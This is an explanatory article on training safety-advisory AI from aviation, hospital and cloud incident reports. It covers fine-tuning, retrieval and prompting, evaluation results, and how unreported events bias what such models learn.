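# Training safety-advisory AI on incident and near-miss reports

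## What are incident databases, and how is advisory AI built from them?

An incident database is a collection of reports about events that caused harm or could have. Airlines, railways, hospitals and researchers who track AI failures keep such databases. A typical report has a free-text narrative, in which reporters describe what happened in their own words, and labels for categories such as event type, severity or cause. A person or a computer model attaches the labels so that others can sort and search the reports. The record also includes later analyses.

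For most of their history, only people read these databases, and there were far too few readers for the volume of text. Developers now use the databases to build advisory AI models, which draw on past reports to classify events, suggest causes or recommend precautions, and leave the decision to people. The quality of that advice depends on who writes the reports, who chooses which ones to publish, and how the models use them. Aviation offers one of the largest and best documented examples.

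### Why collect near misses?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, on instruments. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum altitude, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier, narrowly missing the mountain and landing safely. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no channel existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

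The United flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It provided nearly all the information that the crash later did, without any deaths, which is the basic reason to collect reports of near misses. This reasoning holds only if near misses and accidents have the same causes, which was true of these two flights but may not be true everywhere. NASA (2021) adds that the early signs of a problem can be weak, so analysts sometimes need many reports on a topic before they understand it. Accidents alone are too rare to produce that many reports.

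The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to it. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA concluded that the programme would work better if NASA, which has no enforcement role, received and analysed the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds the system, reporting is voluntary and confidential, and reporters get limited protection from penalties.

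### One report, from submission to publication

A pilot at Los Angeles International Airport noticed that a patch of concrete beside Runway 25L looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that turned onto it could run off the runway. In *ASRS Reporting*, Koteskey uses the pilot's account, ASRS report number 1951947, to show pilots what happens to the forms they send in.

The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and address, a middle part for facts such as weather, airspace and equipment, and space at the bottom for the narrative. ASRS's designers cared most about the narrative. Koteskey quotes one of them, Charles Billings, who believed the value of incident reports lay in careful study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events".

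NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps that follow. Two analysts, from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They give it a broad category and decide how much further work it merits. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports. If a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix now, NASA can send a warning with no names in it. In this case, it sent the airport manager a notice dated 19 January 2023. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel and had to stay, and that its green paint and yellow "X" already met the standards. It said staff would still enlarge the "X" and move it closer to the runway edge.

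If the analysts select a report for full treatment, one of them may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. The analyst then codes the event with labels from the ASRS taxonomy and removes anything that could identify a person or company. A colleague checks the coding. NASA returns the name strip to the reporter as proof of filing, destroys the original report and puts the anonymous version in a public database. Destroying the original protects reporters, but it also prevents researchers from asking them follow-up questions. NASA does not verify or validate the reports, according to a notice on its *ASRS Database Online*.

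ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month. By April 2026 NASA put the usual intake at more than 10,000 a month and the total at over 2.3 million, although only 8,846 reports arrived that February. Most reports now come through airlines rather than directly from the people who wrote them. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed with the White House budget office in September 2025, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them. The airlines use their own forms and pass on selected fields.

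Only a minority of the reports ASRS receives become public. The Flight Safety Foundation estimated the share at 13% for 2008 to 2011 and described the analysts' choice as subjective. An older InvestigateWest article put it at 20%, and Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, blamed flat funding. Both figures are old, but a rough check supports the lower one. NASA researchers trained a model on 262,935 ASRS reports dating up to 2022, about 13% of all the reports the system had received by the end of that year. (The comparison is loose because one published record can combine several reports.) NASA's anniversary newsletter describes the public database as where "the most engaging, pertinent reports reside". Choosing reports this way is sensible for a safety library, but it introduces selection bias into a training set, because the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases that occurred.

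### Four kinds of record

ASRS deliberately excludes accidents and crimes, and its director, Hooey (2019), presented it as a complement to NTSB and FAA data on more serious events. NASA names US healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity as fields that have copied the model. For other databases, no one submits reports, and editors work from press coverage.

| Kind of source | Who writes it | What gets in | Who checks it |
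|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports (ASRS) | The people involved | Near misses, hazards and lesser incidents that someone chose to report | Analysts code a selection; no routine investigation |
| Official investigations (NTSB) | Professional investigators | Mainly accidents | Investigators gather evidence and name a probable cause |
| Hospital reporting systems | Doctors, nurses and other staff | Harm to patients and near misses that staff noticed and filed | The hospital's own safety staff; serious cases may get a fuller inquiry |
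| Databases compiled from news (such as the AI Incident Database) | Editors and volunteers, from published accounts | Events that reached the press or another public source | Editors compare the entry with the published account |

The column on checking matters a good deal for a model, because checked and unchecked causes can look much alike on the page. The cause in an NTSB report comes from investigators who have looked at the wreckage and the data, while the cause in an ASRS narrative is what the reporter believed or was willing to write down.

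### What people use the models for

People want models to sort reports into categories, summarise them, find causes, invent hazard scenarios that have not happened yet, and answer questions from someone who wants advice. Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety*, reviewed 34 studies and found that 57% used ASRS, so the selection made by NASA's analysts affects much of this research.

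According to Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026), the FAA is already deploying a tool from the technology company Palantir that analyses large amounts of data to predict problems with takeoffs and landings. Change is slower at ASRS. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025, one commenter recommended using language models to summarise reports, and another warned that automated processing would harm safety unless it could guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it was considering "enhanced processing techniques", if resources allowed.

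The three main ways to build advisory AI from incident reports are training a model further on them, letting it search them, and giving it one report at a time.

### Fine-tuning: the reports become part of the model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. The early aviation examples started from BERT, a general language model that Google released in 2018. In *SafeAeroBERT*, Andrade and Walsh continued BERT's training on the 262,935 ASRS reports mentioned above and 161,460 NTSB reports. This training hides 15% of the words in a text and adjusts the model until it predicts them well from the surrounding words. It took about two months on three graphics processors. The researchers then trained the model on a smaller set of ASRS reports, with the analysts' labels, to identify whether a given factor, such as weather, had contributed to an event. In *Aviation-BERT*,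 Chandra, Jing and colleagues (2023) trained BERT further in a similar way, with FAA sponsorship, and found that their model beat plain BERT on aviation text-mining tasks.

Andrade and Walsh report that SafeAeroBERT did better than plain BERT on two of four labels, weather and procedure. The weather result means little, though. Of the 1,000 test reports, 871 did not have the weather label, so a program that always answers "not weather" would be 87.1% accurate. SafeAeroBERT's accuracy was also 87.1%, and its other scores match that program's to the third decimal. Its scores on the label for aircraft problems likewise match those from always answering "no". On procedure, the model got 84.5% right, while always answering "no" would have got 85.4%. It seems to have learned how often analysts apply a label but little about which reports they apply it to.

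In this way, the record's proportions become a fine-tuned model's default answers. The mix of sources also affects the model, because it learns to guess hidden words the same way from a pilot's unchecked recollection as from an investigator's finding, and ASRS supplied more of the reports. Andrade and Walsh acknowledge an "inevitable self-reporting bias" in ASRS, including missing reports. After training, all of this is stored in the model's numerical weights, so a user cannot trace an answer back to the reports behind it.

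Fine-tuning made generative models worse in a more recent test. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on writing hazard scenarios that ended in a specified outcome, such as a declared emergency. An output failed if it broke the required format or had the wrong outcome. Llama-3.1-8B failed 4% of the time before fine-tuning and 97% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,000 ASRS reports, mostly because it wrote about the wrong outcome. The other two models also got much worse. With three past reports in the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama's failure rate fell to 12%, about the same as without fine-tuning. The training set was small and the method simple, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, but it does show that training a model on incident reports can make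 it less likely to produce what was requested.

### Retrieval: the model reads what a search finds

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A program turns every stored report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and picks out the reports whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model then receives the question and those reports and writes an answer.

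Ricketts (2024), in *Augmenting an Incident Dataset with ChatGPT*, built such a system from 5,136 ASRS reports on the Boeing 737. Without the reports, ChatGPT said the aircraft had never had a fuel leak. With retrieval, it said leaks had occurred "on two occasions" and described both. The second answer is better because the leaks happened and a user can look up the two reports. But it gave the number as two because Ricketts had set the search to return only the two closest reports, and a search that returned ten would still have limited the count to ten. Ricketts remarks that there were almost certainly more leaks.

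A different problem arose when Ricketts asked what the consequences of a hydraulic failure are. The answer described one crew that lost hydraulic fluid, including a lapse in coordination between the two pilots. It was faithful to its source but did not answer the question, which called for a list of possible consequences.

With retrieval, the model's answer depends on which reports are in the archive and which of them the search returns. The search cannot find an event that nobody reported or that analysts did not select. A search for the closest reports will still return something, and the model may write a confident answer from reports about a different problem. The advantage over fine-tuning is that the user can see which reports the search returned, if the system shows them.

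### Prompting: one report at a time

The simplest method is to give a general model a single report with instructions. The FAA has built prototypes that do this, which the United States presented in *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024), a paper for a meeting of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation. The prototypes start from a risk model, a diagram of what can go wrong before an accident (precursors) and what should stop it (barriers). For each precursor and barrier, the developers write a short statement that is either true or false of any given event. The tool gives a language model the report and one statement at a time, and the model's answers trace a path through the diagram. The model also writes a justification for each answer, which experts can review.

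To test the tool, the FAA had a second program write artificial reports from known paths, then checked whether the tool recovered those paths. Experts also reviewed a random sample of results. The artificial reports are probably the easier test, because the program writing them is given the facts the story must contain. Real reporters leave things out, and the FAA found that these omissions cause problems. If a narrative does not mention air traffic control, the model may still make an assumption about whether a controller noticed the problem. The model also takes words literally. It counted aircraft as "vehicles on the runway" and people sitting in vehicles as "people on the runway".

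A model prompted with an incident report receives only what one writer chose to record, and it can fill the gaps with general knowledge. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, warn of explanations that make sense in aviation terms but have no support in the report. They required their very small model to back its findings with quotations from the narrative. Even with four similar worked examples in the prompt, only 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative, and a genuine quotation may still not support the finding it accompanies.

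The record's other properties matter again when someone adds up the results. The FAA wants to run thousands of reports through the same diagram and calculate how often each precursor occurs, although in its own notes for users of ASRS data it advises against inferring distributions or trends from the data.

Hazard scenarios depend on the record in a less obvious way, through the definition of a plausible event. In the more elaborate version of their system, Mascia and colleagues first let a search algorithm propose a set of causes for a chosen outcome, and then prompt a language model to write the story. The algorithm looks for sets with a high plausibility score. For a set of p causes the score is

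δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p)

where C(p,k) is the number of ways to pick k causes from the set, and δₖ is how many of those combinations appear at least once in past reports with the same outcome. Suppose the proposed causes are icing and a distracted crew. If each has led to the outcome in some report, but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2.

The score counts a single precedent as much as a thousand. This is useful because the score changes little when pilots report one kind of event ten times as often as another, as long as both appear somewhere. But a combination that nobody has reported adds nothing, however dangerous it is. The realism test also favors reported events, since it measures how closely a scenario resembles the nearest of 1,993 ASRS reports that the researchers had set aside. Mascia and colleagues concede that an event without a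 close match may still be realistic, and that their method has no objective way to tell.

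## How well do language models read incident reports?

Researchers usually grade a model by comparing its answers with existing human answers for the same reports. By that measure, models are good at deciding what kind of event a report describes but much worse at working out why it happened. Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old. Newer, stronger models would probably score higher, but their scores would still depend on the quality of the human answers.

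### Sorting reports by type

Hospitals and clinics in the Swedish region of Västmanland file about 13,000 incident reports a year, 5% to 6% of them about medication errors. Each clinic labels its own reports, without central oversight. Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) tested whether o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that newer ones have replaced, could identify the medication reports (*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*). Two pharmacists independently classified 200 reports from early 2024, and the model agreed with their consensus on 192 (96%). Its mistakes included taking the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. Other disagreements were over reports that could reasonably be classified either way.

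The 96% is hard to interpret, because the article calls all 200 "medication error reports" and does not say how many the pharmacists counted as medication errors. If nearly all were, a program that always answered "medication" would have done about as well. The model also had the harder task of identifying where in the process the error arose, using eight categories such as prescription, dispensing and administration. Its answers matched the pharmacists' on 153 reports (76.5%).

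Krifors and colleagues first showed o4-mini examples from the region's archive of 75,000 reports, which more than 500 people had labelled. The model matched the manual labels only about half the time, which the researchers attributed to inconsistency in the examples. Explicit rules raised agreement to about 75%. The final prompt added pharmacists' previously unwritten rules of thumb, and a second prompt told the model to criticise each answer. The model did well after experts replaced the archive's labels with their own judgement. This shows that, in one region, o4-mini can apply pharmacists' rules much as pharmacists do.

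Krifors and colleagues also suggest how to choose which reports a person should check. The model classifies each report three times and reviews each answer, which gives six verdicts. A 6–0 or 5–1 result stands, and a person checks any report with a closer split. This catches reports that the model classifies inconsistently, but not those it consistently gets wrong.

For aviation, SafeAeroBERT's scores on some labels were no better than those from always answering "no". Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, avoided that problem by building a balanced test from 44,597 ASRS reports in which analysts had named the aircraft as the primary problem and an equal number in which they had named something else. RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT that much larger models have since overtaken, read the reporters' narratives and scored an average F1 of about 0.875 out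 of 1 over the two classes. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the real cases that it finds). Models can learn this label well, then, even on a test where guessing does not score well. A much simpler program based on word counts did about as well, so the task may require little more than recognizing certain words.

### Judging severity

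Safety staff need to know which reports to read first. Severity is a harder label for models to learn because people disagree about it. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the raters actually disagree, and Dₑ is how much they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In *Cross-cultural adaption and inter-rater reliability of the Swedish version*, a study of a frailty scale, 12 nurses who assessed the same 10 cases reached 0.969. When 28 employees of an American radiation oncology department rated incident severity, they reached only 0.376, which means they disagreed about 62% as much as chance would predict. Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) cite that figure in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, from an earlier study of their own department. They also show how missing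 details can make agreement difficult. One report describes the use of a wrong headrest in a single treatment session but omits the treatment site and the planned number of sessions, so a reader cannot tell whether the error was serious.

Beidler and colleagues trained two models on the department's reports, of which they had 7,094. One was a support vector machine, a classifier that works from word frequencies and predates language models. The other was BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT that is now several generations old. The task was to identify reports that a weekly staff panel had rated 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The score used, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen severe report above a randomly chosen milder one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The support vector machine scored 0.82 and BlueBERT 0.81.

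On 59 reports that staff had edited for clarity, the support vector machine scored 0.85 and BlueBERT 0.76, while individual employees scored 0.81 against the committee's consensus. Beidler and colleagues accurately describe this as similar to human performance, but that is a low standard when the humans agree so poorly.

The models also did badly on reports from outside the department that supplied their training data. On reports from SAFRON, an international collection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the support vector machine scored 0.42 and BlueBERT 0.56. Further training on a few hundred SAFRON reports raised BlueBERT's score to 0.78. When that version flagged half of the test reports, it caught 31 of the 39 severe ones and raised 27 false alarms. SAFRON uses a different severity scale, which the researchers had to convert, so some of the drop may come from differences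 in how "severe" was defined. Even so, the models seem to have learned how one department writes and rates its reports, along with whatever they learned about severity.

Rare events cause a further problem. *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2017) tested support vector machines on Australian hospital reports in their natural proportions. In one set of 5,950 reports, only 23 had the highest risk rating. Across two such sets, the classifiers found 83% to 84% of the highest-risk reports, but only 7% to 11% of the reports they flagged as highest-risk actually were. A hospital might accept this, since missing a dangerous event is worse than reading ten extra reports. Newer models should raise fewer false alarms, but even a small error rate on thousands of ordinary reports can produce more false alarms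 than there are extreme reports to find.

### Extracting facts and writing scenarios

Extraction identifies the separate facts in a report and how they are connected, whereas classification gives the report one label. Nanyonga and colleagues tested extraction on the analysis sections of 300 NTSB reports using SmolLM2, a very small 2024 model that its developer has since replaced. The model had to list items such as events, hazards, human factors and technical factors, and mark which ones contributed to or resulted in others. Three aviation specialists had prepared a reference list of 3,763 items and 467 causal links.

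Without a worked example, the model's F1 for items was 3.7%. One example raised it to 30.8%, and four examples chosen for their similarity to the report raised it to 32.3%. Even then the model missed more than three quarters of the items. Its F1 was 24.7% on long reports and 43.6% on short ones. Its best score for causal links was 7.0%, partly because 41% of the links it produced broke the required format, often with a slightly misspelled label.

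A larger model, Qwen3-8B from 2025, did much better on 35 of the same reports, with best scores of 51.4% for items and 34.6% for links. SmolLM2's best scores on those reports were 36.9% and 7.3%. The low scores are therefore mainly evidence about very small models and do not show how the strongest current models would do. But both models scored lower on links than on items, and the specialists also found links harder. The reference list grew from 248 links in an earlier version to 467 in the final one, after the reviewers had reconciled their differences, although the accident reports had not changed. Scoring the same model answers against each version could lead to different conclusions about how many real links the model had missed.

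Scenario writing is even harder to grade because there is no correct answer. Mascia and colleagues tested realism by comparing each scenario's factors, such as weather and flight phase, with those in the closest real report. The score is the number of shared factors as a percentage of all the factors in either account. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that Meta has since superseded, averaged 20% without examples and 46% with three past reports to work from. The fine-tuned version reached 56%, but only on its few valid scenarios. Search and causal discovery programs that use no language model did about as well as Llama with examples.

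These scores show that a model can combine factors in ways that resemble past reports, so a model that copied an old report with small changes would score very well. The scores do not show whether the story makes operational sense, which the researchers left to expert reviewers.

### Finding causes

Root cause analysis is a structured inquiry into why an event happened, looking beyond the last action before it. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the background and event description from 19 published cases and asked for root causes, lessons and actions. A national panel of experts had already analyzed each case. Five medical physicists compared the models' answers with the panel's analyses. Two of them reviewed each case independently, without knowing which model had written which answer. All four models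 date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Model | Precision (match with panel's analysis) | Recall | Share of causes the physicists judged correct | Answers with invented or unsupported content | Overall rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 11% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 32% | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 29% | 4.3 |
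| o3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 61% | 3.8 |

These are good results for first drafts. Most of the invented content was minor, such as an explanatory detail that the case description did not support, and it usually did not change the recommended actions. But the physicists often disagreed about quality. Two physicists rating the same answer gave it the same overall rating only 43% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 76% of the time. An automatic comparison of wording could not replace their judgment, because it scored o3 at 0.79 and GPT-4o at 0.83, a small gap for two models that invented content at such different rates.

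The physicists accepted some causes that the panel had not listed. They judged 92% of Gemini's causes correct, while 70% matched the panel's analysis. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes found real causes that the panel had left out. The extra causes could also be plausible guesses that played no part in the incident. The physicists judged from the written case and their own experience, which might not be enough to rule such guesses out.

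In one case, a model produced no root cause analysis despite firm instructions to do so, and it failed every measure. The experts then looked at the case again and concluded that nothing had gone wrong and that the "incident" was a routine alert during daily imaging. The other three models had written explanations that the case did not support. The scoring penalised the only right answer because it was based on the assumption that every report has a root cause.

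Models did far worse on failures in cloud computing. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked eight models to identify it from the title and a summary. They checked by hand 375 answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all 2025 models with newer successors. Only 99 (26.4%) named the right cause, and seven of those did so precisely. The three models did about equally well.

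In July 2022, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, stopped Google customers from attaching files to support requests. In a typical failure, a model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database", which mostly restates the symptom. Tran and colleagues point out that official explanations often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. A model can take A from the summary, get B wrong and still share many words with the official answer. The three models averaged between 79 and 82 out of 100 on each company's reports on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, even though three quarters of their causes were wrong.

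The comparison with radiation oncology is somewhat unfair, because the cloud task may often have been impossible. A customer's failure to upload a file, for example, does not show which setting an engineer changed. The medical case descriptions were fuller, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may have contained clues to the causes. The medical cases were also public, so the models may have been trained on the panel's analyses. The cloud reports were public too, although the low scores on that task suggest that this did not help much. The models rarely answered that they could not tell, which should worry users. They declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 answers that Tran and colleagues checked by hand.

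### Agreement with the record, and truth about events

All the accuracy scores above measure agreement with something a person wrote, whether a label, a list of facts or an official analysis. If analysts mislabel 10 reports out of 100, a model that labels all 100 correctly scores 90%, while a model that reproduces the analysts' labels, including the 10 wrong ones, scores 100%. Developers who train on the same labels also push their model towards the analysts' mistakes.

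When several models agree on how to classify an incident, a careless misreading is less likely, but they can all be wrong if the report is wrong. For example, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which checks a ranking of AI security risks against 6,639 recorded incidents, used three language models to vote on the category of each incident, and all three read the same text.

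In ASRS, the analyst who chooses a report's primary problem also writes its short public synopsis. Ihshaish and colleagues found that language models predicted the analyst's choice slightly better from the synopsis, typically 19 words long, than from the reporter's narrative of about 178 words. The synopsis may be clearer, and it may also already contain the analyst's judgement, which would give the model part of the answer.

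A fairer test uses answers from outside the text. Ihshaish and colleagues studied 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display made by GE Aerospace, whose parts transactions recorded which component staff had replaced. Each repair also had three written accounts. At identifying the replaced component, a neural network of an older type than today's language models scored 0.33 (again an average F1) when it read the customer's complaint, 0.78 with the technician's diagnosis and 0.91 with the note on the finished repair. None of the design changes they tried moved the model's score by more than 0.09.

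The tests described earlier use NTSB analysis sections and published radiation oncology cases, which were written by people who had already investigated the events. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would handle a report that a nurse or pilot filed an hour ago, when advice might be most useful.

The parts ledger was also imperfect. GE engineers examined 168 cases in which the model's answer, based on the technician's report, differed from the ledger. In 126 of them the report and the ledger were inconsistent with each other, and only 35 were clear model errors. The engineers could see the model's answer, which may have influenced them, and they did not check cases where the answer matched the ledger. The ledger also records which part somebody replaced, which may not be the part that failed.

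Instruments can record an event more directly than a written report does. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) defined a hard landing of an Airbus A320 as one in which the recorded vertical acceleration reached 1.5 g, and found 282 among 37,929 flights. The data didn't depend on a pilot noticing a hard landing or admitting to it, and they included ordinary landings too. Xu and colleagues then had language models, including the long-superseded GPT-3.5, classify a sample of the landings and explain them from the flight data. Those data can confirm that a landing was hard, but not an explanation such as the pilot raising the nose too late.

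Testing whether a model's conclusions match what actually happened would take more information than most incident databases hold. The sample would have to come from all flights or all patients, so that it included events nobody reported. In hospitals, that might mean searching medical records for harm. Someone would have to establish what happened without relying on the text the model reads. The model should receive only material that existed when a person needed the advice, and it should get credit for saying so when that material does not settle the question.

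Causes are harder to check, because even a complete recording of an event does not show what would have happened if one factor had been different. Cloud engineers could deliberately break a test system, write up the symptoms and check whether a model identifies the fault. Flight simulators allow similar tests, to the extent that crews behave in them as they do in the air. Such tests would be unethical on patients, so the best available check in medicine is an investigation by people who have examined the equipment and spoken to everyone involved, though they can also be wrong.

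## What does a model learn when many events are never reported?

To find out what a reporting system misses, someone has to search for events without relying on the reports. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), a watchdog for federal health programmes, has done this twice for hospitals. Both times it used a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

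### How much harm hospitals record

The more recent study began with a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers searched their medical records and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. They counted temporary as well as lasting harm, and known side effects as well as mistakes. They thought better care could have prevented 43% of the events. In 2023 the inspectors asked the hospitals whether their own safety systems had captured each event, and received answers about 266.

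HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that hospitals missed 49% of patient harm events. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals definitely captured the remaining 94 events, or 35%, so the share missed could be between 49% and 65%.

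Hospital staff said that most of the unreported events did not count as something to report. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, because they saw them as a normal part of treatment. They could not separate another 20% from the patient's underlying illness, and recording was not standard practice for 16% (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Another 4% happened after the patient had gone home. Staff said that only 8% were events their systems should have caught. They gave these answers about five years later, and someone who had kept quiet out of fear might well not admit it.

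Hospitals can defend not reporting an expected side effect, since it may teach them little and staff have limited time for paperwork. But the inspectors found that definitions of harm varied widely, so one hospital may record an event that another would leave out. If a developer pools reports from many hospitals, the reports may not show which definition applied.

The gap looks smaller than it used to. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that incident reporting systems missed 86% of 293 events among patients discharged in October 2008. Part of the improvement may come from a wider measure, since the newer study also counted events that other surveillance systems caught. Of its 94 captured events, medical record reviews flagged 54% and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Advisory AI usually learns from narratives that staff write,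 and probably fewer than 35% of events have one.

Studies that count only staff reports get much lower figures. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study, found that health professionals had reported 2% of the adverse events identified by record review. It cites an earlier study by Sari and colleagues in which the figure was 5%. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that found staff reported about 4% of the events identified by searching patient records for warning signs, such as an abnormal laboratory result.

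The Dutch researchers found 441 patients with an adverse event in their records and 348 patients who appeared in a staff report, a complaint or a legal claim. Only 16 patients were in both groups. Some complaints will have been about less serious problems, but the small overlap suggests that record review also misses adverse events.

Even fewer events led to an investigation or came to the attention of anyone outside the hospital. The inspectors could tell what happened next for 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made improvements after 11, Fierce Healthcare reports. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body. They reported 5 of those 15, and another 7 voluntarily. One hospital left out an infection because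 staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. Two of the events that hospitals should have reported to their states but didn't had contributed to patients' deaths.

Outside bodies therefore learned of 12 of the 266 events, or less than 5%, not counting reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. A model trained on a state or national collection would have data on a similarly small share of events. Training on hospitals' investigations, the records most likely to explain causes, would not add much more.

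### Which events go missing

The 2012 study shows that the events hospitals missed were far from random, so the ones they captured are not a reliable guide to which kinds of harm are common. This table lists the five most common kinds of harm that the study's reviewers found, plus falls.

| Kind of harm | Found by reviewers | Captured by incident reporting systems | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
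| Delirium or another change in mental state, related to medication | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Pressure ulcer (milder or ungraded) | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Low blood sugar, related to medication | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Excessive bleeding, related to medication | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. All 5 falls were reported, so the true reporting rate for falls could plausibly be as low as 55%. None of the 24 cases of fluid overload were reported, so the true rate there could be as high as 12%. In the reports, falls tie for second place among these six problems and fluid overload comes last, whereas in the medical records fluid overload is second and falls are last.

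Hospital administrators told the inspectors they feared that underreporting would pull resources towards preventing falls, because a fall happens at one moment and is easier to identify than a blood clot, which develops over a longer period. A model that ranks hazards by the number of reports would skew its advice in the same way.

Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm in either study, and in the 2025 study they were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care.

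Reporting can vary just as much within a single kind of event. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared hospital claims with the assessments in which nursing homes must record residents' falls. The assessments are standard forms, not incident narratives, but they also depend on what staff choose to enter. The homes left out 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that led to a major injury and a hospital stay. The share left out ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. If residents had serious falls equally often in both places, South Dakota's reported rate would be more than twice DC's.

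The government publishes fall rates so that families can compare homes. Homes with the lowest published rates had left out almost two thirds of the falls that inspectors found, while those with the highest had left out about one third. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a home that leaves out falls lowers its own rate. One large New York home with the top overall rating had reported 3 of its 13 serious falls. A model trained to recognise safe homes from the published rates would partly be learning to recognise homes that leave out falls.

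### Whose harm goes missing

Reporting may also depend on the patient's race or ethnicity, though the evidence is mixed. Schulson et al. (2020) studied 141,877 stays at a Boston hospital and compared the events that staff reported voluntarily with those that an automated system detected. After adjustment for other differences, the automated system found 11% more events among Black patients than among white patients. Staff, however, reported events for Black patients at 0.96 times the rate for white patients (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.01). If the automated figure reflects the true difference in risk, staff were about 14% less likely to report an event when the patient was Black (0.96/1.11 ≈ 0.86). This is a rough estimate, because the two methods do not detect the same kinds of event.

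Other studies are harder to interpret because they have no independent count of harm, so fewer reports about a group could mean less reporting or less harm. *Race Differences in Reported Harmful Patient Safety Events* examined 5,038 cases in one health system and found a higher proportion of white patients than expected, with differences between hospitals and event types. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity*, which covered obstetric and gynaecological patients at one hospital, found fewer reports than expected about Asian patients and about those who declined to give their race. It found no racial or ethnic difference in which cases a departmental committee reviewed.

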